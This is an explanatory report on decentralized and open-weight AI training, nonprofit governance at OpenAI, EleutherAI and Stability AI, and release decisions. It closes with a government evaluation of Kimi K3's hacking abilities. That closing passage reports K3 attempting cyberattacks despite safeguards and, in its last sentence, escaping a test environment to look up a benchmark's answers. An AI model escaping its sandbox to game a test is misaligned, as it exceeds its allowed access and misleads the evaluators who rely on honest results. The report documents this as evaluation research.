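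INTELLECT-2 needed different checks because it divided the work differently. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training an existing Alibaba model, QwQ-32B, to reason better. Outside machines used the model to answer mathematics and programming problems, and trusted central machines used the answers to update the weights. Answering problems takes less memory than training, so people could take part with consumer graphics cards. More than 800 machines took part, according to Epoch AI.

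A cheat might save money by running a smaller model, so each machine had to send a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with its answers. A checker can recalculate the fingerprint up to 100 times faster than the machine wrote the answer, because it already has the whole text and doesn't need to generate it one token at a time. The system also chose the problems, so that nobody could pick easy ones, and checked for answers that stopped suspiciously early.

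The checker can save more time by testing only a random sample, as long as the penalty is high enough. If cheating saves s, the reward is w, the penalty is L and the chance of a check is q, honesty pays when:

s < q(w + L)

Suppose a batch of answers earns $1, cheating saves $0.60, and the system checks one batch in ten. To make cheating unprofitable, the penalty must be more than $5 on top of the lost $1 reward. Losing the reward alone would not be enough, since it would cost a cheat only $0.10 per batch on average.

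### What the runs produced

Lidin and colleagues tested several models in the same way on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, where random guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Weights | Training text (tokens) | Who supplied the machines | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 30 approved donors | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 24.2% |
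| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 participants, open to anyone | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | One data-centre cluster | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Meta | 65.6% |

Consilience comes from Nous Research, a start-up that runs a training network called Psyche. Psyche's machines used another method, which sends the biggest changes first and saves up the smaller ones. Consilience scored no better than guessing, but the score is for a version from the first run, before Nous had finished training the model. Size and method alone evidently don't produce a good model.

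Covenant-72B did slightly better on MMLU than Llama 2 70B after training on little more than half as much text. It scored about four points lower on two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B also benefited from several more years of research into which training text works best. The last stage of its training used 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, more than a quarter of it instructions with answers. This may be one reason its final MMLU score is six points above the 61.1% that *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports for the model.

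The comparison with Llama 2 is good evidence that a network of strangers can train a model of this size about as well as a data centre can. But Llama 2 was more than two and a half years old when Covenant-72B came out, and by then volunteers could download far stronger models for free.

Prime Intellect went back to a data centre for its next model, INTELLECT-3. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) explain in *INTELLECT-3* that the model has 106 billion weights and uses 12 billion of them for each token. The company started from a base model that Z.ai had published rather than pre-training its own. The additional training and related experiments took two months on 512 H200 chips in one cluster, according to the paper.

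That is about 740,000 chip-hours, or $1.8 million at $2.50 an hour, and an H200 normally costs more to rent than an H100. So Prime Intellect probably spent more on improving someone else's model than Covenant-72B's final pre-training run would have cost in a data centre. It can treat part of this spending as product development because it sells the same training tools to customers. Intel Capital, one of its investors, says Prime Intellect has more than 6,000 customers.

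### The dispute over Bittensor

Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, a month after publishing the model. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network "decentralization theatre". According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026), three people had to approve changes to the network, and Bittensor presented this as shared control. Dare said that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves really made the decisions.

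Dare accused Steeves of cutting off payments to Covenant's part of the network, taking away its power to moderate its own community channels, and selling tokens publicly to pressure the company. Those payments were the team's income, according to Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor 'Decentralization Theatre,' Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%*. Bittensor's token, TAO, fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement, then rose to $294.

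Steeves, who had helped write the paper that introduced Covenant's scoring system, didn't answer the accusations directly. He said that Bittensor would tie control of a project to how long its owners commit to keeping their tokens, so investors could see when an owner was preparing to leave. Some users blamed Dare for not warning the project's backers before leaving.

The accusations come from one side of a dispute about money and may be exaggerated. But the dispute shows that even when a training run is spread across 70 machines, whoever can stop the payments can stop the training, because few participants would keep expensive chips running for nothing. The finished model wasn't at risk, since anyone could already download it, but the team had to find another way to pay for the next one.

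### Are paid participants volunteers?

The network paid people in tokens for training Covenant-72B, so they weren't volunteers. The people who donated computing power to INTELLECT-1 were closer to being volunteers, at least those who weren't acting for a company.

Each Covenant-72B participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are newer and more powerful than H100s. Even at the H100 price of $2.50 per chip per hour, eight would cost $14,400 a month. That is an investment for a business or a wealthy enthusiast, who will compare it with other uses for the chips.

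Crowding out is probably a minor concern here because participants have little recognition to lose. The ledger identifies them by number, and supplying chips doesn't show an employer much skill. A bigger risk is that the pay changes with the token's price. Someone whose costs are in dollars may have to leave when the price falls, even if she believes in the project.

Smaller machines can take part if the network splits the model as well as the data. Pluralis Research, another start-up, gives each machine only some of the model's layers, so none has to hold the whole model. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis trained a model with 7.5 billion weights this way on a volunteer network.

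Who owns the weights depends on the licence as well as the method. Covenant AI published its model under an Apache licence, so anyone can sell it. Someone who supplied a tenth of the chips has no claim to a tenth of the income, because tokens were their only reward. Participants in a network like Pluralis's could in principle keep the pieces of the model private, charge for its use and share the proceeds. That would give them a stake in the result, but the model would no longer be open-weight.

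### How far these runs are from the frontier

Epoch AI found that the compute used for training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold a year for frontier models. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years.

The compute gap between models trained over the internet and the largest models probably didn't shrink in 2026. Covenant-72B used about as much compute as the top of the range Epoch AI gave for earlier internet runs. If frontier compute grew fivefold again during the year, the largest models now use about 5,000 times as much as Covenant-72B did. A single project could quickly narrow the gap by training over the internet with several times the record compute.

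Epoch AI doesn't expect slow connections to be the main obstacle, because developers can still combine several ways of sending less data. It is less sure that the networks can attract enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, is the largest precedent for donated computing. At its peak it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly 40 times what Covenant-72B needed and enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. But many of its volunteers ran it on ordinary home computers, which are much harder to use for training a large model.

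Bitcoin's participants have bought about $30 billion worth of equipment, which would be enough for a frontier-scale run at 2025 standards if they had spent the money on AI chips. They bought it because they expected to sell the coins at a profit. An AI network that paid contributors in tokens would need token buyers to be just as confident, even though anyone could download the finished model without owning a token.

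## What happens when groups aiming at AGI need revenue

OpenAI and EleutherAI both set out to keep advanced AI from belonging to a few companies. Announcing its launch as a non-profit, OpenAI (2015) promised to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". It has since described its mission as ensuring that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. EleutherAI objects to leaving decisions about AI to employees of a few companies that develop it for profit.

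The aims of sharing AI and sharing its benefits can conflict. A company could give everyone a free chatbot based on AGI and still keep the weights, the research and all the decisions to itself. Whether OpenAI has kept its word depends largely on whether it promised to share AI or only the benefits of AI.

### OpenAI's early promises

OpenAI's 2015 announcement leaned towards sharing AI itself. OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world, but it didn't promise to release every model.

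Openness was also a way to recruit. Three days before the launch, Elon Musk told his co-chair, Sam Altman, that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Three weeks after the launch, research director Ilya Sutskever wrote to the other leaders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He worried that someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware could use published work to build an unsafe system. He added that sharing everything was still right for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

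OpenAI (2024) quoted this email to show that Musk had never expected it to give AGI away. Its main text left out the remark about recruitment, which appears in VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*. Secrecy for safety's sake also suits a company that sells access to its models. Sutskever evidently didn't invent the argument to protect sales, since he made it three years before OpenAI had investors to satisfy. But the people who joined because of the public announcement could not have known that OpenAI's leaders already expected to share less.

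### Why donations weren't enough

OpenAI's backers said in 2015 that they had committed $1 billion, but by OpenAI's account, the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In early 2017, its leaders concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, mostly for compute. At $2 billion a year, the roughly $135 million raised would last about three and a half weeks.

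Musk and the other founders discussed a profit-making company later that year. OpenAI says the talks failed because Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. He left in February 2018, and that December he wrote in an email that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, so its account of the quarrel is one-sided. The December email is still good evidence that both sides thought donations were not enough.

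OpenAI (2019) then created a profit-making arm, OpenAI LP, to pay for compute and to offer employees a stake, as start-ups do. The non-profit's board controlled it. Each investor's return was capped, at 100 times the investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap went to the non-profit. If one of them invested $10 million and the stake earned $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the non-profit the other $2 billion.

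*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares how OpenAI described itself in its tax filings. In the filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI said it was trying to build AI "as part of a larger community" and wanted to share its plans openly. It dropped that sentence from the filing for 2018. It still described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in the filing for 2023, long after it had begun taking investors' money. The filing for 2024 omits that phrase and any mention of safety.

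### What the non-profit gave up in 2025

In late 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless it restructured and removed the limits on investors' profits. It proposed ending the non-profit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there, pressed it to keep the non-profit in control. OpenAI completed a revised plan on 28 October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit.

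The foundation also exchanged its claim to profits above the limits for 26% of the company's shares. Let V be the total value that the company eventually creates for its owners, and C the most that investors and employees could have received under the old limits. In a simplified version of the old system, the non-profit received nothing until V passed C, and then V − C. Under the new system it receives 0.26V. The two are equal when:

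V − C = 0.26V, so V = C / 0.74 ≈ 1.35C

The table uses an invented C of $500 billion.

| Total value | Non-profit's share under the old limits | Value of a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new stake is better for the foundation if OpenAI does moderately well and much worse if it does spectacularly well. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimates the transfer to investors at hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's 2019 forecast supports his case. The company expected success to create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe investors and employees, and in that outcome the new stake would be much worse for the foundation.

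However, the table leaves out the foundation's warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI also might never have become so valuable if it had had to repay the $6.6 billion and couldn't raise more. The non-profit would then have held a larger share of a less valuable company.

### What the foundation still controls

Gioino writes that the foundation "ceded 74% control", but its share of the profits and its power over the company are separate. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held about 27% of the shares after the restructuring, slightly more than the foundation, yet only the foundation appoints directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out its main powers:

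- It appoints all the company's directors and can remove them.
- The company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the business or major assets, or give other shareholders a vote on directors.
- Its safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits.

The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. In its *November update*, Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, welcomed this rule as a foundation for the other safeguards.

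The rule doesn't cover prices, or whether to publish weights when safety isn't the issue, so directors can consider profit in those decisions. The memorandum doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish models or research. The foundation would also struggle to publish them itself. It can use the company's technology for free, but the arrangements must preserve the value of the intellectual property, and giving away a leading model would destroy much of it.

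The foundation's independence is another weak point. At first, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, though one more of them had to leave that board within a year. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His criticism overlooks November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. But he returned within days, after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, so the episode also shows how hard it is for a board to use this power against the company's staff and funders.

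Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, reports that after the restructuring, the foundation held $167 billion in shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, or 0.025% of that wealth. The comparison is a little unfair because the foundation had received the shares only two months earlier and can't spend them like cash. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) committed the foundation to spending $25 billion on health research and on protecting society from AI's risks. That would share some of the benefits of AI, but it wouldn't give outsiders the models.

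Microsoft has much better access. It can use OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI, according to Fortune (2025).

### The promise that no court ruled on

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had broken a commitment to remain a non-profit. OpenAI replied that it had never promised this, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In May 2026 an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims. Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose.

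The verdict removed an obstacle to going public, and OpenAI filed to do so in June. Altman argued at the time that AI should be widely distributed rather than in the hands of a few companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). In September he postponed the offering, saying that AI safety and alignment had to come first (Revell, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, 2026). Public shareholders wouldn't elect the directors under the current structure, but a falling share price would still put pressure on the board.

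OpenAI relied mainly on employees and donors rather than volunteers. It offered the wider community published research and released a good deal, including GPT-2 and later gpt-oss, but not the weights of its strongest models.

### EleutherAI's unpaid researchers

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, which OpenAI had kept closed. One of its goals, according to an early web page, was to build a model of GPT-3's size and release it to the public for free. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), the group's own account of how it worked, describes most of the early members as programmers and hobbyists rather than academic AI researchers.

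EleutherAI never built a model as large as it had planned. A worldwide chip shortage delayed the machines that CoreWeave was lending it, and its biggest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022 with about a ninth as many weights as GPT-3. It was still the largest freely available English language model at the time. EleutherAI kept its promise to work in the open by making the weights, the training data and most of the discussions public.

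Nobody had promised EleutherAI's volunteers money. In the group's first anniversary post (EleutherAI, 2021), several said they had gained skills, made friends and had a lot of fun. One had found his first stable job partly through people he met there. But because the group worked in public, outsiders could take an idea from the chat and publish it without crediting anyone. Phang and colleagues considered this an acceptable sacrifice. They also found that volunteers often lost interest or delivered work late.

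After GPT-NeoX-20B, so many leaders left that the remaining members wondered whether EleutherAI was finished. Founders Connor Leahy and Sid Black started Conjecture, an AI safety company, and others went to OpenAI or Stability AI. EleutherAI's history of the period gives two reasons for the departures. People won't keep doing boring work without pay, and the group was teaching volunteers skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to use those skills for free. This fits Lerner and Tirole's theory of delayed rewards, and it implies that a project will lose its best volunteers sooner if volunteering is a good route to a job.

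Stella Biderman, a researcher who had turned down offers from language-model companies, reorganised EleutherAI as a non-profit institute. When EleutherAI announced the institute in early 2023, it reported that over twenty regular contributors were now doing research full time. Today it has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers, though the two figures may not count the same people. Companies such as OpenAI and Google have hired away its employees at three or four times their pay, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*.

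The institute also stopped trying to build the largest open model. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth among public models, and researchers no longer needed EleutherAI to supply large models. It turned to studying how models learn, testing them, and making open-weight models safer. EleutherAI says this had always been the plan. The 2021 post supports that claim, since it already described building large models as a first step towards research, though the claim could also be a convenient explanation after falling behind.

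### Stability AI's sponsored communities

Stability AI, the London start-up behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, tried to pay for open work with investors' money. It gave EleutherAI critical support during the reorganisation. It also backed CarperAI, which split off from EleutherAI to build free tools for training models on human preferences. By early 2023, CarperAI had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers. Stability AI also worked with Harmonai, a community that made music models.

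The sponsorship also drew people away from the communities. Stability hired most of EleutherAI's image-generation specialists. They could still publish their work as open source, but EleutherAI's server gradually lost that line of research.

By October 2023, Stability couldn't pay its bills. An internal forecast seen by Forbes put compute spending for the year at $99 million. The company had underpaid Amazon by $1 million for July and didn't plan to pay $7 million for August on time. It also owed Google $1 million and CoreWeave $600,000, bringing the total to $9.6 million before the September and October bills. A former employee quoted by OSnews said Stability might not have profited from its models but the "broader ecosystem" had benefited hugely.

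The founder, Emad Mostaque, had also fallen out with two of his main investors, Coatue and Lightspeed (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024, *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI's 'complicated' founder*). He resigned in March 2024. *Instability at Stability AI* links his departure to the company's finances and the loss of key staff, while Mostaque said he was leaving to fix the concentration of power in AI.

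The sponsored groups kept what they had already published, including EleutherAI's Pythia models. EleutherAI was well placed to survive because it had become a separate non-profit before the crisis and had grants from several foundations. CarperAI was more exposed. Its founder, Louis Castricato, later co-founded the start-up Synth Labs.

Stability AI's purpose has changed, and it now describes itself as a maker of products for professional creatives (Stability AI, 2026). In the same August announcement, it reported $76 million in new funding from investors including Electronic Arts and the three largest music companies. Music companies have an interest in controlling who trains on their recordings, so they're unlikely to want Stability to go back to giving music models away.

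### LMArena's voters

Volunteers for LMArena supply judgements rather than code. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site as Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A, leaving ties aside, is:

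P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. Each vote has little effect, but together the votes produce a ranking that developers advertise and investors watch.

The founders turned the project into a company in 2025 and raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million. Voters had received what the site offered them, free use of leading models and a public leaderboard, but they got no shares. This may seem fair to someone who votes in a few seconds while using a chatbot for her own purposes. Benkler's theory of small contributions would predict that such people keep voting after the site becomes a business.

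The change matters more for the ranking's independence. A company that sells testing services to developers is ranking its own customers, which gives it a reason to favor them that an academic project mostly lacks. But the company also has a reason to protect its reputation, since a leaderboard that people distrust is worth very little.

### Whom should open models free?

EleutherAI argues for openness on the grounds that profit-making companies have a reason to play down their models' risks and discourage outsiders from looking for them. Biderman has defended this argument since EleutherAI's early days. Companies reply that publishing weights is risky because nobody can recall them. EleutherAI partly accepts this, and now works on safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Its argument is strongest for research, because outsiders can't verify a company's safety claims if they can use the model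 only on the company's terms.

In *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, the sociologist Kelkar (2026) argues that free software began as a political project to give computer users freedom, but that open source ended up freeing developers instead. He attributes this to changing circumstances and to people sharing source code for different reasons, rather than to a betrayal.

Open weights could make companies more independent without doing the same for their users. A company can download Kimi K3, run it on its own servers and stop depending on OpenAI. Someone who uses that company's app still can't see which instructions the model has received or stop the company from replacing the model. A model that runs on their own laptop gives them much more control, even if it is weaker. Advocates who want to free users should therefore care most about small models and easy-to-use software, while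 those who want to free researchers need training data and intermediate versions of models to be released.

Kelkar is responding to the computer scientist Ben Recht, who wants researchers to build a community outside the big laboratories, with its own people, data and compute. Recht complains that small innovations on small models now have no impact. Muon, which came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, is a counterexample, but it reached the frontier only because companies such as Moonshot paid for the training runs.

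Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the White House on AI in 2025, argues that a world of open models ends in state provision. If hosts that pay nothing for training keep undercutting developers, taxpayers are among the few who could still pay for it. Governments already do this on a small scale, as with the French supercomputer that trained BLOOM. Frontier models cost far more, but there are other ways to fund them, such as Nvidia's chip sales and Moonshot's fees from hosts. State provision would also make a government the owner instead of a company. Citizens can vote out a government, but it may want to keep a powerful model secret for military reasons.

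### Does the need for revenue corrupt the aim?

Investors gave OpenAI $6.6 billion on terms that would have turned the money into debt if OpenAI kept its limits on their profits. OpenAI removed the limits, which supports the view that profit corrupted it. But profit doesn't explain everything, because OpenAI's leaders were already planning to become less open when it was a charity with no investors.

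The need for revenue explains why OpenAI took investors' money, but not why it kept its best models closed. People usually argue that without revenue there would be no frontier model to share. EleutherAI's history supports this, since the largest model it built with volunteers and borrowed chips had 20 billion weights. Stability's history shows that investors' money doesn't last without sales. But a company that needs revenue can still publish its weights. Moonshot has investors and customers, and it published K3.

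What happened to OpenAI's promises seems to have depended partly on who could enforce them.

| Promise | Where OpenAI made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| To encourage researchers to publish | A public announcement in 2015 | OpenAI kept its strongest models closed |
| To give the non-profit all returns above a limit | Agreements with investors from 2019 | A 26% stake and a warrant replaced it in 2025 |
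| To keep the non-profit in control | The same agreements, under state charity law | It survived after two attorneys general stepped in |

The differences between the three promises are plausibly explained by who could enforce them and had reason to, though one company's record can't prove a rule. Volunteers who read the 2015 announcement had no contract. Investors had contracts, but they gained from removing the limits, so they had no reason to defend them. Only the promise of control had outside officials with both the duty and the legal power to protect it. A community that wants a sponsor's promise to last could ask for a contract it can enforce itself, or get the weights published under a permissive licence before the sponsor's interests change.

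## Who decides and who gets credit in shared projects

A contract or a permissive licence can protect the public's access to a model, but somebody still has to decide what to train, which contributions to accept, when to release the model, and who may use its name and keep any income. A project can let anyone propose an experiment and still have one person decide when to release the model.

### How three projects decide

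EleutherAI began without formal membership. Anyone could join its chat server, and people were members if they considered themselves members. According to Phang and colleagues, a project typically started when someone with a question ran a few experiments alone, recruited volunteers in the chat, then asked for a share of EleutherAI's chips. The project might get its own public channel, where others could follow its progress and offer help. Nobody needed permission to start a project, but a large run depended on getting the chips.

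EleutherAI's staff keep tighter control of software that other people rely on. One of its developers told Linåker and colleagues that the staff welcome suggestions for the training and evaluation libraries but make the final decisions, because a careless change could break users' systems. When no employee has time to lead an official project, the staff sometimes ask the volunteer who suggested it to lead it.

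EleutherAI has also become less suited to beginners. In 2022, Phang and colleagues reported that people with little computer science experience and no research experience had become core contributors within weeks. EleutherAI now asks people who want to learn about AI research to mainly observe, though it also runs a mentored summer programme for them.

Marin publishes its experiments and training logs as well as its models, as Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, explain. The contributor guidelines from Marin set out how an experiment should proceed:

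1. The proposer opens a public issue (a discussion page) on GitHub. She describes the change she wants to test, how she will measure the result and what she expects to happen.
2. She submits code for the experiment, with a test small enough for a local chip and an estimate of the full cost.
3. Reviewers check the code and the results of the small test.
4. If they approve, the full experiment goes ahead.
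5. She adds the results and her analysis to the original issue.

Naming the measure in advance makes it harder to mistake luck for success. Suppose a change has no real effect, and a researcher checks ten unrelated measures that each have a 5% chance of showing a false improvement. The chance that at least one will show an improvement is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The public record also helps people who disagree with a choice. For example, Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links the choice of tokenizer to the discussion and training runs behind it. But the guidelines don't specify who may approve an expensive run, and whoever approves these runs has much of the power over what Marin trains.

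Meta made all four decisions about Llama itself, though users could send it requests.

| Decision | EleutherAI | Marin | Meta's Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to train | Members start projects, but large ones need shared chips | Contributors propose experiments and reviewers approve them | Meta decides |
| Which contributions to accept | Staff decide for the main libraries, and participants for their own projects | Reviewers decide after a small public test | Meta decides, and may consider requests |
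| When to release | Project leaders decide, usually after open discussion | Most of the work is public from the start | Meta decides |
| Who may use the name and earn income | Permissive licences let anyone sell what they build | A permissive licence lets anyone sell what they build | Meta sets naming rules and requires the largest companies to ask permission |

EleutherAI has little income from its models to divide, but it does have grants and donations. When the group became an institute in 2023, EleutherAI's *The View from 30,000 Feet* named the people who would run it, and they gained control of the budget. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* describes sharing compute with new outside research groups that choose their own questions.

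### How projects record credit

Authorship of a paper is usually the most valuable credit a researcher can get. BigScience's paper on BLOOM lists several hundred authors and groups them by the kind of work they did, so readers can at least tell who prepared data and who worked on training. Companies want recognition too. The Ant Group developer told Linåker and colleagues that companies contribute to open projects partly because they hope to see their names in the next release announcement.

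The commit history shows who submitted each code change, but it often leaves out the person whose idea it was. Marin uses "squash" merges, which combine a proposed change into one commit, with the contributor's description as the commit message. That message may not mention someone who pointed out a crucial mistake during the discussion. The guidelines do ask contributors to link the change to the original issue, so a reader can still find that person's comment.

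When outsiders published EleutherAI's ideas without credit, members responded by citing their own tweets in papers and writing up smaller findings on the group's blog. Phang and colleagues admit this wasn't always enough.

Credit is hardest to assign when many people's data is used to train one model. A dataset's acknowledgements can list everyone who wrote sentences for it, but they can't show how much each person's sentences improved the model.

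Suppose a model scores 60 on a Javanese test. Adding either Ayu's or Budi's data raises the score to 64, but adding both raises it only to 65, because their sentences overlap. If the project measures credit by removing one person's data, the score drops by one point, which makes each contribution look almost worthless. If it instead tests each person's data alone, their gains seem to total eight points, though together they added five.

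The Shapley value, from game theory, is a fair way to divide the gain. Each person's share is the average of what they add across every order in which people could have joined. Ayu adds four points if she joins first and one if she joins second, so her share is 2.5 points. Budi's share is the same.

An exact calculation is expensive because it requires training a model on every possible combination of the contributors' data. Ten contributors would require 1,023 models. At the earlier prices, these would cost about $7,200 in total if each were a small fine-tune and $844 million if each were a model like Covenant-72B. Aya had more than 3,000 contributors, so it would require far more models. Researchers are looking for cheaper ways to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, and EleutherAI lists this among its interpretability team's research subjects.

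Even a perfect method of that kind would leave out the people who write tests. If the developer releases one version of a model rather than another because of a Thai speaker's test, the speaker's work has helped determine the final weights even though none of her words are in the training data.

### What contributors sign

Many projects ask contributors to accept legal terms before taking their code or data. These are the common arrangements for software:

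| Agreement | Who owns the contribution | What the sponsor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer Certificate of Origin, which Linux uses | The contributor, who confirms that she has the right to submit it | Whatever the project's licence lets everyone do |
| Contributor licence agreement | The contributor | Usually also publish it under other terms or use it in a closed product |
| Copyright assignment | The sponsor | Anything an owner can do |

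A contributor licence agreement makes little difference if the project uses the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, because those licences already let anyone put the code in a closed product. It matters much more under a copyleft licence, which requires people who distribute a changed version to share it on the same terms, because the agreement can exempt the sponsor from that requirement while volunteers and everyone else remain bound by it.

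These agreements don't normally give contributors a vote or a share of the income, so a volunteer who wants either has to negotiate for it separately.

Universities may require more paperwork. AI Singapore works within the National University of Singapore, and one of its developers told Linåker and colleagues that most outside contributions need a contract setting out what each partner will provide. Many partners do far more than they agreed to because they want to help the region, which could leave both sides unsure who owns the extra work.

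If data contributors change their minds, a project can delete their sentences from the next version of its dataset, but it can't remove the influence of those sentences from a model that people have already downloaded.

### Why release needs its own rules

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter after someone finds a dangerous flaw, or switch the model off. A developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people who want to misuse the old one can keep it. That makes testing before release more valuable. Testing first is worthwhile if:

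p × H × (1 − w) > D + T

Here p is the chance that the tests find a serious flaw in time to fix it, H is the harm the flaw would otherwise cause, and w is the share of that harm the developer could still prevent after release. D is what users lose from the delay, and T is the cost of the tests.

In an invented example, a model release has a 2% chance of causing $20 million of harm, and testing first costs $250,000, made up of $200,000 in losses from the delay and $50,000 for the tests. If a company hosts the model and could prevent 90% of the harm by switching it off, testing first would save an average of only $40,000. If the weights are public and the developer can prevent none of the harm, testing first would save an average of $400,000, which justifies the delay.

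Someone must also be able to delay a release, and that power belongs to whoever controls the weights and the account that will publish them. At BigScience, Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say. SpeakLeash's founders make the critical decisions about training Bielik, which puts them in the best position to order tests or refuse a release. Other volunteers can only ask for a delay.

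When a model is trained over the internet, nobody may have the power to prevent its release. Each of the 70 or more participants who trained Covenant-72B had a complete copy of the model. If each of 70 people had an independent 1% chance of publishing a copy against the group's wishes, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or 51%. Covenant AI wanted to publish its model anyway, but a similar project that might want to refuse a release has to plan for that before training starts, for instance by giving each machine only part of the model, as Pluralis does.

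### Two decisions by volunteers

In 2019 Connor Leahy, who later co-founded EleutherAI, trained a model to reproduce the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI was then withholding. He announced that he had done it, discussed the risks with others and decided not to publish the weights.

Leahy explained in *Addendum* that his own tests had been unreliable. He had let training data mix with test data, and his published samples came from a version about halfway through training. With OpenAI's help, he found that the model was much weaker than GPT-2. On WikiText2, a standard test of how well a model predicts text, it scored 43.79 and GPT-2 scored 18.67 (lower is better). Leahy thought his model was probably less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, but he still held it back, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model.

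EleutherAI came to the opposite conclusion about its plan to reproduce GPT-3. People had repeatedly raised safety concerns, and members discussed them at length. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* gives their main reasons for going ahead:

- Researchers with little money needed a large model to study, and some safety research requires the weights themselves.
- OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had already shown that such a model was possible, and several well-funded groups were building their own.
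- Hiding language models wouldn't protect society from disinformation, which people could already spread by other means.

Research access was a strong reason for release at the time, when few large models were public. The argument that others would soon build the model anyway is weaker. Every developer can use it to justify its own release, and a free download makes a model much cheaper to get for people who could never train one themselves.

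EleutherAI did rule out releasing a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do. The group never came close to that size. It released its largest model in 2022, and *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) acknowledged that the release might speed up work on more capable models but judged that the benefits to researchers outweighed the risks.

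Withholding the weights would have been only a partial safeguard, because EleutherAI did its research in public. Phang and colleagues note that the group examined major releases carefully but couldn't check every conversation as closely. Someone with enough chips could have learned a lot about building a model just by reading the chat.

### Who tested Kimi K3

Governments paid for the best-known outside tests of Kimi K3. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested its hacking abilities and published the results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 was well behind the best closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model they had previously tested. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts,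 it completed an entire attack on a simulated company network, though the network had no active defenders.

Volunteers got an independent warning before the weights came out, but Moonshot alone decided how to respond. In August, after the release, K3 drew further scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

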